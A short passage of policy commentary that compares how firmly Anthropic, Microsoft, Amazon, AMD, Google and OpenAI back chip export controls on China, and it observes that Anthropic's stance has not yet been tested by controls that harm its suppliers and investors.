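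By these standards, Anthropic shows the most conviction, while Microsoft, Amazon and AMD largely follow their commercial interests. Google and OpenAI have said too little about sales to China for anyone to judge. Even Anthropic's record is incomplete, because no chip control has yet hurt its business very much. A control that hurt Google and Amazon as badly as the current ones hurt Nvidia would be a much harder test, because those two companies supply Anthropic's computing power and own part of the company.
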